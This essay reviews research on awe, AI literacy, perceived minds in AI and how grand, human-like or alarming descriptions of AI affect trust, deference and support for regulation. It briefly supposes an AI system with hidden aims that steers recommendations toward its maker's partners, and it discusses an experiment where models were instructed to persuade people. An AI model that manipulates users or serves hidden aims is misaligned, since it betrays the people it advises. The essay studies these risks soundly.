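Awe at an AI system may work differently from awe at Yosemite. A string of digits gives almost no sign of who made it, while a chatbot answers questions, apologises and calls itself "I", so people could see a mind in it even without awe. Awe might even follow from the belief that a mind is present, as in many accounts of religious revelation, where people are awestruck by a god they already take to be there. A survey that found a correlation between awe and belief in AI minds would not show which came first.

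Expectations may also affect whether people see a mind in AI. The experiment with dots suggests that people see what they have been told to expect, especially when the evidence is unclear, and laypeople have little clear evidence about what goes on inside a language model. Someone who has read that AI systems are conscious might see a mind in one without feeling awe. Descriptions that make AI sound both grand and human-like could produce awe and the belief in a mind separately, making it look as if one led to the other.

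Lack and colleagues argue that seeing a mind in an AI system doesn't make people defer to it unless they also think it has superior knowledge or authority. People in awe of an AI system probably do think highly of its ability, because people feel awe when something exceeds their expectations. But then its performance impresses them, and believing it has a mind may not make them any more deferential. People accept a calculator's answers almost without question, though they don't think it has a mind.

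Believing that a mind is at work matters more when people judge goodwill, because something without a mind, such as a calculator, can't be on anyone's side. A used-car dealer has a mind and knows far more about cars than most customers, but sensible customers still bring a mechanic because of what they think the dealer wants.

Suppose a small-business owner uses an AI system to choose suppliers. A bad choice costs her $200. Checking a recommendation costs $20 of her time and always shows whether it is bad, so checking is worthwhile if she thinks the chance of a bad one is above 10%. At first she sees the system as a tool, puts that chance at 8%, and doesn't check. Then something it does convinces her that it has a mind. She now thinks its recommendations will be bad 5% of the time if it is working for her and 60% if it has other aims, such as steering business to its maker's partners.

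| Her estimate of the chance that it has other aims | Chance of a bad recommendation | Is checking worth it? |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.1% | No |
| 9.1% | 10% | Break-even |
| 30% | 21.5% | Yes |

In the first case, believing that the system has a mind gives her even less reason to check than before, while in the last it makes her start checking. A chance of only about one in eleven that the system has other aims is enough to make checking worthwhile. The figures are invented, but they show why researchers would learn little about deference from an experiment that measured only whether people saw a mind in an AI system. They would also have to ask what people thought the mind wanted.

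A little evidence suggests that people look for minds when things go badly. Maij and colleagues cite a 2009 study of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. Players more often believed their opponent was a human rather than a computer after bad outcomes than after good ones. If people respond to AI systems in the same way, loan applicants whom a system rejects, and who therefore have a reason to appeal, will be more likely to see a mind behind the decision than those it approves.

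## Awe felt toward AI and willingness to use it

Awe experiments have mostly studied awe of landscapes, but in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) asked people about awe of AI itself. People who knew less about AI felt more awe of it and were more willing to use it or have others use it. Tully and colleagues argue that awe helps explain this willingness. If so, awe might also lead the least informed users to accept AI's mistakes, but these studies measured only willingness to use AI, not deference to it.

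In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2025), Longoni recalls that the finding came out of work on another paper, whose reviewers had asked the team to test whether its results depended on how much people knew about AI. The team couldn't find a suitable test of knowledge, so they wrote one and checked whether it predicted willingness to use AI. It did, but in the opposite direction from what they expected.

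In four polls, between 64% and 74% of respondents wrongly predicted that people who know more about AI want to use it more. All 36 executives surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who know more about AI.

### Seven studies of AI literacy

Tully and colleagues define AI literacy as objective knowledge about AI, including how it works, good practice in using it and the rules that govern it. In six of their studies, participants took a multiple-choice test with 17 or 25 questions. Study 1 instead compared countries, using an index of AI skills, jobs and education.

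| Study | Sample | Measure of willingness | Change with each extra right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 countries | Share of adults with favourable views of AI products | About 6 percentage points lower if a country's AI skills score doubles |
| 2 | 234 students | Using a chatbot for assignments (1 to 5) | −0.05 |
| 3 | 401 adults | Past use of five kinds of AI tool (1 to 5) | −0.09 |
| 4 | 1,006 adults | Preferring AI to a human for five tasks (1 to 7) | −0.10 |
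| 5 | 1,000 adults | General readiness to adopt AI (1 to 7) | −0.04 |
| 6 | 1,099 adults | Preferring AI to a human for 26 tasks (1 to 7) | −0.05 |
| 7 | 1,006 adults | Preferring AI to a human for ten tasks (1 to 7) | −0.12 or +0.08, depending on the task |

These differences are modest. In Study 4, someone who got ten fewer of the 25 questions right would score about one point higher on the seven-point scale. That person might still prefer a human, because 4 means indifference and moving from 2 to 3 only weakens the preference for a human.

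Countries with more AI expertise also differ in other ways. When Tully and colleagues controlled for human development, the link in Study 1 shrank by about 40% but remained significant.

### Magic and awe

The proposed explanation concerns tasks that seem to require human qualities. Predicting which jokes people will find funny, for example, seems to require a sense of humour. Someone who knows how software finds patterns in data can see how it might do this without finding anything funny, but someone who doesn't may find the result magical, feel awe, and want to use the system.

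Study 4 tested part of this explanation on a nationally representative American sample. Participants rated their agreement with seven statements, such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". People with lower test scores agreed more, and in a mediation analysis this sense of magic accounted for roughly a fifth of the link between low literacy and preferring AI.

Only Study 5 measured awe. Participants thought about AI that powers products and services, then rated four statements on a seven-point scale, including "I experience feelings of awe" and "I perceive vastness and I feel my jaw drop". They also rated how magical and capable AI seemed and how much they feared its effect on humanity. The table compares someone who got 9 of the 17 questions right with someone who got 15. The correlations follow from the reported test statistics.

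| Rating | Person with 9 right, compared with person with 15 right | Correlation with test score |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness to adopt AI | 0.24 higher | −0.07 |
| AI seems magical | 0.78 higher | −0.21 |
| Awe of AI | 0.84 higher | −0.21 |
| AI is capable | 0.42 lower | +0.15 |
| Fear of AI | 0.54 higher | −0.11 |

Literacy is more clearly linked to awe (B = −0.14 per correct answer) than to willingness to use AI. It explains about 4% of the variation in awe and 0.5% of the variation in willingness.

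Tully and colleagues then tested the whole chain, from knowing less to seeing magic, feeling awe and being willing. This is serial mediation, which multiplies three links:

indirect effect = a × b × c

The indirect effect is a × b × c, where a is the change in perceived magic with each extra right answer, b is the change in awe with each extra point of magic, and c is the change in willingness with each extra point of awe. In the study, a is −0.13. If b were 0.7 and c were 0.4 (invented values), the indirect effect would be about −0.036. Tully and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of −0.05 to −0.02, so the indirect effect is statistically significant. It is also about as large as the whole link between literacy and willingness.

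But Tully and colleagues did not randomly assign any of the variables in this chain. People who already like AI may be more likely to call it magical and awe-inspiring, in which case the willingness comes first. That order could fit the same correlations.

The questions make this problem worse, because enthusiasm could raise scores on both the awe and the readiness questions. Someone who agrees with the readiness statement that AI products "make my life easier" will probably also agree with the awe statement that she is witnessing something grand. A person who dreads AI could also agree with another readiness statement, that AI products will profoundly change one's daily life.

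The awe questions also leave out part of what psychologists mean by awe. They cover vastness and physical reactions but not a need for accommodation, so a person could score highly without needing to revise their ideas of what machines can do. One question is about goosebumps, which McPhetres and Shtulman found people often report without having them.

### More afraid and less impressed

In Tully and colleagues' Study 5, participants with lower AI literacy were more willing to use AI even though they thought it less capable and feared it more. The fear questions were about serious harm, such as AI turning against humans or making them obsolete. When the researchers controlled for fear and perceived capability, the link between low AI literacy and willingness to use AI became stronger.

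In follow-up tests to Study 6, people with lower AI literacy considered AI less ethical and did not consider it more capable. So their willingness to use AI doesn't seem to come from a high opinion of it.

This fits awkwardly with one argument for deference, that awe leads people to believe a system knows better than they do and so to accept its answers. But the people who felt most awe in Study 5 may still have been those who thought AI most capable. Tully and colleagues report how literacy relates to awe and to perceived capability, but those results don't show how awe and perceived capability relate to each other. Two things can both be associated with low literacy and still be unrelated, or even negatively related, among people with equally low literacy.

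Some of the less literate participants may have felt threat-based awe, but the awe questions don't distinguish it from the pleasant kind.

### Editorials and fact-checking

If the link exists because people see AI as magical, it should be weaker for tasks that don't seem to require distinctly human qualities. In Study 6, participants chose between a human and an AI for 26 tasks, such as recommending a romantic partner or predicting student performance. The link was weaker for tasks that other people had rated as more objective or less dependent on human qualities.

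Those tasks differed in many ways, so in Study 7 Tully and colleagues compared pairs of tasks from the same field. They randomly assigned participants to consider either tasks such as writing an opinionated editorial for a news outlet or tasks such as checking facts for it.

People with lower literacy were again more willing to use AI for the editorial and similar tasks, but less willing to use it for fact-checking and similar tasks. A person with six fewer right answers would score about 0.7 points higher on willingness for the first set and 0.5 points lower for the second.

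This is the best evidence for the theory, because the researchers randomly assigned the type of task. It's still indirect, since the study didn't measure whether people saw AI as magical or felt awe. People who know about AI may simply be better judges of where it works well, and may have thought it good at checking facts and poor at having opinions.

Much of the work operators supervise is more like fact-checking than writing editorials. An insurance clerk who knows little about AI may be wary of letting it calculate payouts but willing to let it write letters of condolence. If awe leads to over-reliance, people who give or take personal advice may be at greater risk than those who process invoices.

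### From willingness to unchecked mistakes

None of the seven studies gave participants a wrong answer from an AI system to see whether they would catch it. In slides for an October 2025 webinar, Tully and colleagues warn that low literacy "can lead to uncritical adoption", but they present this as an implication for businesses rather than a finding.

Study 2 comes closest to measuring whether people check an AI system's work. Students saw a page that ChatGPT had written about a war, then said how they would use such a system for four assignments. The fourth point on the scale was to let the system complete the assignment and correct any errors before handing it in, and the fifth was to "submit it as written". Choosing between these means choosing between caution and deference, at least for a report on the First World War, which could contain factual errors. But Tully and colleagues averaged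 the scale or compared any use with none, and neither analysis separates the students who would check from those who wouldn't.

A new analysis of the public data could separate them, but it couldn't show that awe was responsible, because Study 2 did not measure awe. A student might also hand in an essay without reading it because it was due in an hour.

Low AI literacy could make some people check AI advice more. Tully and colleagues tested people's actual rather than perceived knowledge, and Longoni warns against concluding from the results that ignorant people overestimate themselves. Someone who knows she understands little about AI may ask a relative whether a chatbot's pension advice makes sense, while a confident programmer may not ask anyone.

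None of these seven studies varied awe itself, so they can't show that awe causes willingness or deference. *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* describes an experiment with part of the necessary design. Its 1,400 participants read about three advances in either AI or other sciences, matched by field, and those who read about AI reported less religious conviction afterwards. The same design could test whether AI's achievements inspire more awe than other discoveries, and whether readers then catch fewer of an AI system's errors. But this experiment measured religious conviction, which provides little evidence on either question.

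Another limitation is that Tully and colleagues collected their data before the paper appeared in early 2025, so participants had not seen the systems of 2026. Newer systems can do more that might inspire awe, but people are also more used to AI. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of weekly ChatGPT users in early 2026 at 900 million. Someone who found a chatbot magical in 2023 may now think of it much like a search engine.

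### Does knowing more about AI put people off?

*Latent profiles of college students' AI literacy* (Zhao, Liu and Gao, 2026) found the opposite link between literacy and acceptance. In its survey of 975 Chinese students, those with higher AI literacy were more accepting of AI. The correlation was 0.63, far larger than the one between test scores and readiness in Study 5.

The two teams mean different things by literacy. Zhao and colleagues define it as the ability to understand, use and evaluate AI, plus awareness of its ethical implications. A student who uses AI every day will probably become better at using it, so a measure that includes this ability should correlate with acceptance almost automatically. Tully and colleagues avoided this by testing knowledge alone, and they criticise earlier research for often measuring how competent people feel. The studies also differ in country and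 age group.

Both results could be right. Zhao and colleagues found that students' perceptions of what AI could do for them partly explained the link. In Study 5, people who knew more about AI also thought it more capable. Knowing more about AI may therefore make people more willing to use it because they see what it is good for, but less willing because it seems less magical. Which effect is stronger would depend on the task, as it did in Study 7.

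Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalysed Study 3, the only one of the seven that asked about past use of real products. The overall link held up under several statistical methods, but it differed between tools. These are the predicted chances that someone had not used a tool in the past six months, holding age, income and other characteristics at their averages:

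| AI literacy | Writing assistants such as ChatGPT | Other AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Very low (two standard deviations below average) | 27% | 50% |
| Very high (two standard deviations above average) | 35% | 82% |

People with low literacy were clearly more likely to have tried the other tools: image generators, productivity software, website design services and health apps. For writing assistants, the link was not significant (p = 0.387), but it became significant (p = 0.010) when Inouzhe Valdes used the original paper's control variables, so a link can't be ruled out.

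This pattern counts against the awe explanation. If magic and awe drive the link, it should be strongest for writing assistants, because a chatbot that writes sympathetic letters seems more human than software that sorts an inbox. Perhaps ChatGPT had already become too familiar to seem magical. Inouzhe Valdes did not test the role of magic and suggests comparing how magical the different tools seem.

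Careless answers might also explain some of the results. A participant who clicks at random will do badly on a knowledge test and will appear to have used obscure tools that most people truthfully say they have never used. Between 65% and 78% of participants answered "Never" for each tool except writing assistants. Random clicks would matter less for writing assistants, where truthful answers were more spread out.

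The same problem could affect the awe ratings. If most attentive people deny that AI makes them gasp, someone who clicks at random will look awed by comparison. But carelessness would also lower scores on a general-knowledge quiz, and in Study 3 the link remained when Tully and colleagues held those scores constant. In most of the studies, they also excluded people who failed attention checks. I doubt that carelessness accounts for the whole link, but with correlations this small, it could matter even if it were uncommon.

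### Thinking about God

Some research links acceptance of AI to the small self. *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* (Karataş and Cutright, 2023) reports eight preregistered experiments with 2,462 participants in total. People who were thinking about God were more willing to consider AI recommendations and relied less on human ones, for choices ranging from food and entertainment to mutual funds and dental procedures.

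Karataş and Cutright argue that thinking about God makes people feel small, which reminds them that humans make mistakes. People then rely less on human advisers and are more willing to accept AI because it isn't human. Karataş and Cutright also tested whether people accept AI because it is mysterious in the way God is, and found no support for that.

Here, thoughts of God make people feel small, and they then rely more on AI, so they aren't yielding to whatever made them feel small. They also lose confidence in other people, which distinguishes this from ordinary self-doubt. The insurance adjuster with the fire claim, for example, at first gives equal weight to her own estimate, her colleague's and the AI system's. If she then decides that human errors are twice as large as she thought, the weights on her own estimate and her colleague's each fall to 17%, the AI's rises to 67%, and her combined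 estimate goes from $5,000 to $5,500, even though her opinion of the AI hasn't changed.

Cutright has suggested that companies could use awe-inspiring material to make customers more open to AI recommendations. That advice goes beyond what the experiments showed, and other researchers have since failed to reproduce some of the results behind it.

Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024), in *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, repeated the five online experiments, closely following the original procedures. According to FORRT's *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, the effects were not statistically different from zero. Four of them were between r = 0.00 and r = 0.03, and an r of 0.03 is a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations between the groups. Moore and colleagues did not attempt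 the other three experiments and could not explain why the effects did not replicate.

The title of Karataş and Cutright's *Reply to Moore et al.* (2024) names two factors that might affect the result: whether participants followed the instructions, and what they thought of AI beforehand. Both are reasonable to examine, but comparing only people who followed the instructions can undo the benefit of random assignment. Devout people may be more likely to write seriously about God, so the participants who remain in the God group may differ from the comparison group in how devout they are, as well as in what they had just been thinking about.

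Research in Japan suggests that the explanation may fail because people can feel small without losing confidence in human judgement. In *How thinking about God transforms self recognition and AI preferences*, Hitsuwari, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) ran two studies, with 168 and 120 participants, in which people wrote about either God or their daily activities. Writing about God made people feel smaller in both studies, but the researchers found no effect on how they saw human imperfections, how they judged AI-generated art or what they preferred in investment decisions. The samples could easily have missed a modest effect, and the researchers suggest that people who see the divine as close and equal to them may respond differently from people who see it as absolute.

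Feeling powerful may also make people more accepting of AI. In two experiments in *Feeling powerful and less emotional*, participants who felt more powerful, for instance after playing a role that gave them power, were less averse to AI in medical care. If a lack of power has the opposite effect, threat-based awe, which involves feeling powerless, should make patients less willing to accept a medical AI system. This doesn't directly contradict Karataş and Cutright, because feeling small is different from feeling powerless. But awe could then either increase or decrease willingness to use AI, depending on which feeling is stronger.

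### Asking a chatbot for moral advice

Zheng and colleagues studied people's usual religious habits instead of prompting thoughts of God. In two preregistered surveys of 695 Americans in total, people who prayed and attended services more often also asked AI chatbots for moral advice more often (r = 0.31 and 0.33). They did so despite public warnings from religious leaders, including the Pope, about relying on AI.

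The main reason seems to be that religious people ask for more moral advice in general. How often participants consulted 13 other sources, none of them religious, accounted for about 72% of the link in the first survey and 45% in the second. Seeing chatbots as trusted moral authorities accounted for another 21% and 23%.

The second survey also measured how human-like people found chatbots and how much they valued respect for authority. Neither accounted for a significant part of the link once Zheng and colleagues tested all the explanations together. The result for human-likeness fits Lack and colleagues' view that seeming human isn't enough to make people defer.

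The surveys measured how often people sought advice, but not whether they followed it or felt awe. Frequent users may even be cautious. For example, a woman who asks a chatbot, her sister and an old teacher whether to report a colleague's expenses fraud can compare their answers, and may notice if the chatbot's differs from the other two.

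## How grand and alarming descriptions of AI affect the public

Most people know the most capable AI systems only through other people's accounts. A retired teacher who uses a chatbot for recipes may hear in a single news broadcast that AI has proved a famous theorem and that it could wipe out humanity. If awe of AI makes people more cautious or more deferential, the wording of such reports could matter a great deal.

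Researchers can vary wording easily, and several teams have done so, but they have varied different things. An awe-laden description stresses an AI system's vastness, mystery or more-than-human power. A human-like description uses words such as "thinks" and "decides", and an alarming one stresses harm. Here is the same imaginary mortgage software described in each way, and in plain terms:

| Description | Example |
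|---|---|
| Plain | The program uses past loans to predict which applicants will repay |
| Awe-laden | It has absorbed more loans than a banker could read in a thousand lifetimes, and nobody can follow its reasoning |
| Human-like | It studies each applicant, thinks the case over and decides whom to trust |
| Alarming | It could shut thousands of honest families out of buying a home before anyone notices |

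Descriptions of AI are often both grand and alarming, and scholars who study AI policy documents sometimes group the two qualities together. *WHO and artificial intelligence*, for example, uses a category of "strong" narratives that covers human-like abilities, superintelligence and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe). That category is too broad here, because a text could make AI sound dangerous without making it sound mysterious.

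### Human-like wording

Critics of describing AI in human-like terms expect it to make people overrate AI and rely on it too much. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such wording changes people's opinions. They gave Americans seven or eight pages of articles about either large language models (the technology behind chatbots) or the recommendation systems that suggest films and products. Half the participants read a version that described the AI in human-like terms, and half read a technical version. The final sample for this comparison was 718 people who had passed a reading test.

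Participants answered questions before and after reading. Their answers were used to measure 13 outcomes, such as views on who is responsible when AI causes harm and how well safety testing works. The researchers compared the two versions using Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another. The data favoured no difference between the versions on 12 outcomes. The result was inconclusive for the other, whether AI will match human teachers.

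Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation*, found much the same for trust. They showed 954 people eight pairs of products, such as two tutoring apps, and randomly chose which product in each pair got a human-like description and which got a technical one. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the product with the human-like description. But the products were invented, so participants had no output to check.

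These experiments provide little evidence about awe. In both of Hou and colleagues' versions of the articles about language models, participants read about the models' "runaway success" and that nobody fully understands them. The versions differed in whether they described this gap in understanding as being about how the models "think" or about "the mechanisms behind them". To test awe-laden wording, researchers would have to remove the mystery from one version and leave the rest unchanged.

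### News about what AI can do

In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) used news of real achievements, which might inspire awe however they are described. In spring 2024, they randomly assigned 1,491 American adults to read three short excerpts about advances in either AI or other science. Participants then rated how much they trusted each advance.

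| Field | AI excerpt | Other excerpt | Trust in the AI advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | What GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 can do | How babies learn language through rhythm | 0.75 standard deviations lower |
| Medicine | Software that detects cervical cancer in images | An early-stage mRNA treatment for ovarian cancer | 0.23 lower |
| Dating | Chatbot companions such as Replika | Brain chemistry and romantic love | 1.22 lower |

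The researchers measured trust only after people had read the excerpts, so the results don't show that news about AI reduces trust. The excerpts also differ in more than whether they involve AI. Trusting a finding about babies means believing it, while trusting a chatbot companion may mean being willing to confide in one. The medical excerpts are the best matched, since both describe new tools against cancer, and the gap in trust between them was the smallest.

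Nikolova and Angrisani's mediation analysis found that excitement accounted for about half of the gap in medicine, apparently because readers found the AI tool less exciting than the mRNA treatment. Excitement is different from awe, and the report on the AI tool dated from 2019, but researchers still can't assume that news about AI inspires more awe than other science news.

### Alarming texts

Hou and colleagues gave another 97 people unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI. One article warned that AI might soon "rival the immense power of nuclear weapons", a description that conveys both alarm and awe. After reading, people had a worse view of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor over 147,000) and less confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor about 37). The evidence was inconclusive on whether they had become more worried about humans losing control of AI.

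The change in views of AI's effect on society is hard to doubt, but the change in confidence in testing is less certain because the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the articles. The later questions may have drawn gloomier answers regardless of what people had read. Comparing these 97 people with those who read neutral articles would have helped rule this out, but the researchers analysed the alarmed group on its own.

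If the loss of confidence in safety tests is real, it could lead people to demand better tests or to conclude that a law requiring tests would be pointless.

A March 2026 event at Harvard also changed opinions. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a talk and answered objections from a moderator and the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on the 89 people who completed surveys before and after. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly bad rose from 40–60% to 60–80%. Of the 15 people who had heard little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimate, and the other eight didn't change theirs.

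The attendees had chosen to come to the talk, there was no comparison group, and one of the researchers was the speaker. Still, the newcomers' confidence in their estimates rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Researchers generally expect awe to make people feel less certain, so if the talk awed the newcomers, it did not have the expected effect.

### Do warnings of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

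Critics often object that such warnings distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. A control group saw none.

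The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who saw the headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which was just short of significant after correcting for the number of tests. In the larger third experiment, their ratings were 0.11 points higher, which was not significant. People rated present harms as more likely than catastrophes whatever they had read.

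This fits the argument of *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that one worry about AI usually adds to another. But reading five headlines is much less exposure than years of news coverage. The experiments also measured the opinions of individuals, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. An agency with few inspectors has to choose which problems to send them to, even if voters worry about several at once.

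*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reviews the claim that talk of existential risk distracts people from AI's present harms. It finds the claim largely unsupported, because attention to those harms has held steady or grown alongside discussion of existential risk. Such talk may still have distracted people, since attention to present harms might have grown faster without it.

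### Support for regulation

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment on support for government action, a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a fictitious politician's statement about what AI and automation would do to jobs and the economy, and the rest read nothing. Of those who read nothing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene.

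| Statement | Change in share wanting intervention |
|---|---|
| Pessimistic: worse working conditions and fewer jobs | +6.7 percentage points |
| Balanced: an uncertain future with gains and losses | +4.0 |
| Optimistic: higher productivity and new jobs | −2.6 |

The pessimistic statement therefore raised support to about 71%. The optimistic statement, the closest here to a grand description, lowered it. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, similarly found that Americans who read positive messages about AI's environmental effects supported regulation less. But the optimistic texts in both experiments stressed AI's benefits, and a text could stress AI's power without promising benefits.

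People who want politicians to act also do not necessarily act themselves. Battiston and colleagues offered participants real petitions on Change.org. About 43% said they would sign one, but only about 3% did. Reading the optimistic or balanced statement made people about three percentage points less willing to sign. The balanced statement therefore increased demand for political action while apparently making people less inclined to press for it.

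Campaigners have tried to find out which warnings would move people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, who repeatedly saw four at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, and messages about existential risk ranked lowest. But this method only compares messages with one another, so even the lowest-ranked message might work better than no message. People may also be poor judges of what would move them.

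These texts affect opinion less than the wording of a poll question does. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters in which support for oversight ranged from 59%, for national-security testing of the most capable models, to 78%, depending on the framing. Some of that gap may reflect different views of different policies, but a campaign could still choose the framing that suits it.

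### A warning about motives

None of these outcomes shows whether people became harder to mislead. Orchinik and Rand (2026) came closer to testing this in two experiments with 3,208 Americans, reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. Some participants first read a short warning that language models make mistakes, may present one side of an issue and "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate". Everyone then discussed a political topic with a model instructed to change their mind.

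Without the warning, people's opinions moved towards the model's side by about eight points on average on a 100-point scale. The warning reduced this shift by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 60%). Telling people which side the model would argue for made no detectable further difference. The warning did not significantly change trust in generative AI, which fell by less than one point out of 100.

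The warning may have worked better than this suggests. The models mostly argued against people's existing views, and people with strong views tend to give milder answers when asked again, even if nobody tries to persuade them. If opinions move eight points without a warning and four with one, but two points of each shift would have happened anyway, then the model moved unwarned people by six points and warned people by two. In that case, the warning reduced the model's influence by two thirds rather than half.

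This is good evidence that a description of AI can make people more resistant to it, but resistance isn't always caution. The model tried to persuade people in every conversation, so the experiment can't show whether they became better at telling good arguments from bad or just less willing to change their minds. For an operator, the first would be a rise in sensitivity (d′) and the second a change in bias (c). Orchinik and Rand say future work should look for ways to make people more discerning rather than more sceptical in general.

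The warning is also nearly the opposite of an awe-inspiring description. It gives readers a specific reason to check the model's output, namely that somebody may have instructed the model. Learning only that the model is vast and beyond human understanding gives them no such reason.

### Worry and acceptance in the same people

Surveys suggest that alarm about AI often goes together with acceptance of it. In Tully and colleagues' research, people who knew less about AI feared it more but were more willing to use it. A campaign that frightened people about AI might therefore not make them use it less.

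Ding, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Risk Reduction*, describe "vigilant trust", which is openness to AI combined with continued attention to its risks. From a survey of 10,294 adults across China, they analysed the 6,617 who gave definite answers on whether they would accept AI in uses such as medical robots and self-driving cars. People who saw more risk were slightly more accepting (r = 0.11), but acceptance was much more strongly linked to seeing benefits (r = 0.49). People more open to automated technology in general saw both more benefits and more risks.

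I would not conclude much from a correlation of 0.11. Some people tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire, which would raise their scores for both risk awareness and acceptance. Leaving out everyone who answered "do not know" may also have removed many of the least confident people. And the survey measured awareness of risk, so it can't show that these people check what an AI system tells them.

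Fear does go with lower trust in some places. Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026), in *Beyond the machine*, surveyed 1,040 people in Britain and 2,195 in Japan in November 2024. These are the averages on scales from 1 to 7:

| Measure | Japan | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| "AI scares me" | 4.48 | 4.88 |
| Optimism about AI | 4.30 | 3.65 |
| Trust in AI | 3.41 | 2.48 |

In Japan, average fear and optimism were both above the scale's midpoint of 4. With other attitudes held constant, each extra point of fear was associated with about 0.10 points less trust in Japan and 0.18 points less in Britain.

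However, Japanese workers who expected AI to replace them trusted it slightly more. Pickering and colleagues suggest that people in an ageing country with too few workers may see automation as a necessity. Workers who think AI could do their jobs may also trust it because they rate its abilities highly, even though it threatens them. There was no clear link in Britain, so the pattern may not be general.

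People can be hopeful about AI and still want more regulation. In a 2026 Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 43% of those who expected AI to have a very positive impact on the country thought the government had done too little to regulate it, according to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*. So a description that makes people more hopeful need not turn them against oversight, although the optimistic political statement did turn a few people against it.

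Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of hypothetical regulatory proposals. Respondents chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. The preference for safety was stronger among people who saw AI as risky and among those who saw its consequences for society as unpredictable.

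Unpredictability is the part of this closest to awe, since people can't easily fit something unpredictable into what they already understand. But its link to support for regulation is a correlation, and people who already favour strict rules may be more inclined to describe AI as unpredictable. People who knew more about AI also supported regulation more, so if mystery does increase support, it is evidently not the only thing that can.

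### Magic and responsibility

*Enchanted Determinism* (2020), by Alexander Campolo and Kate Crawford, gave critics of grand descriptions of AI their best-known phrase. Campolo and Crawford use it for a way of talking about deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI. Such talk is enchanted because it presents these systems as magical and beyond explanation, and deterministic because it credits them with great accuracy in classifying people and predicting what they will do. They argue that this combination shields the systems' makers from responsibility.

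Suppose a bank refuses a woman a mortgage and tells her its software has found a pattern no human could see. She can't dispute the pattern because nobody can describe it. The bank also says the software is accurate, which makes it seem unnecessary to ask who chose the data or who decided to let the software make the final decision.

Other critics object more to exaggeration than to mystery. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), experts complained that popular stories about AI drew more on science fiction than on the technology, and that they distracted the public from what AI could do at the time. Some claims that would have been exaggerations then are now accurate, so a rule against grand descriptions would exclude some true ones. In 2022, no AI system was good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, but Kestin and Soares note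 that AI has since reached that level.

The opposing view is that the public will not support strong oversight unless it understands how powerful these systems are, because few voters would accept costly rules for a program they see as a better spellchecker. Defenders also object when critics tell people to stop discussing catastrophe. *Big bang, low bar* criticizes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday".

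The two sides may be talking about different parts of an awe-laden description. Suppose a law requiring independent tests of AI would cost a household $50 a year, and a voter supports it if

expected harm from AI × share of that harm the tests would prevent > $50

| How she has heard AI described | Expected harm per year | Share prevented | Benefit of the law | Does she support it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
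| As ordinary software | $100 | 40% | $40 | No |
| As powerful but possible to test | $400 | 40% | $160 | Yes |
| As powerful and beyond understanding | $400 | 10% | $40 | No |

These figures are invented, but they show how both sides could be right. She starts to support testing when she learns that AI is powerful, but stops when she hears that nobody can understand it, because she no longer thinks tests would work. She might then prefer a ban on building such systems, since people can enforce a ban without understanding the systems.

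No experiment described here varied power and mystery separately. Hou and colleagues' alarmed readers lost confidence in safety testing, which fits the last row, but the articles they read varied many things at once. The experiments give little support to the narrower claims that human-like wording immediately changes what people think of AI, or that headlines about catastrophe make individuals care less about present harms. They do support the claim that warnings can increase demand for government action, at least when the warnings are about jobs. Because the participants were members of the public, the experiments reveal little about whether talk of magic protects companies from scrutiny, which depends largely on courts, journalists and regulators.

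In November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes laws for companies building the most advanced AI. The laws would require risk assessments and outside testing, and would let the government block risky training. Amodei used the power of AI as a reason to scrutinise companies, including his own, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that grand claims about AI always protect companies from scrutiny.

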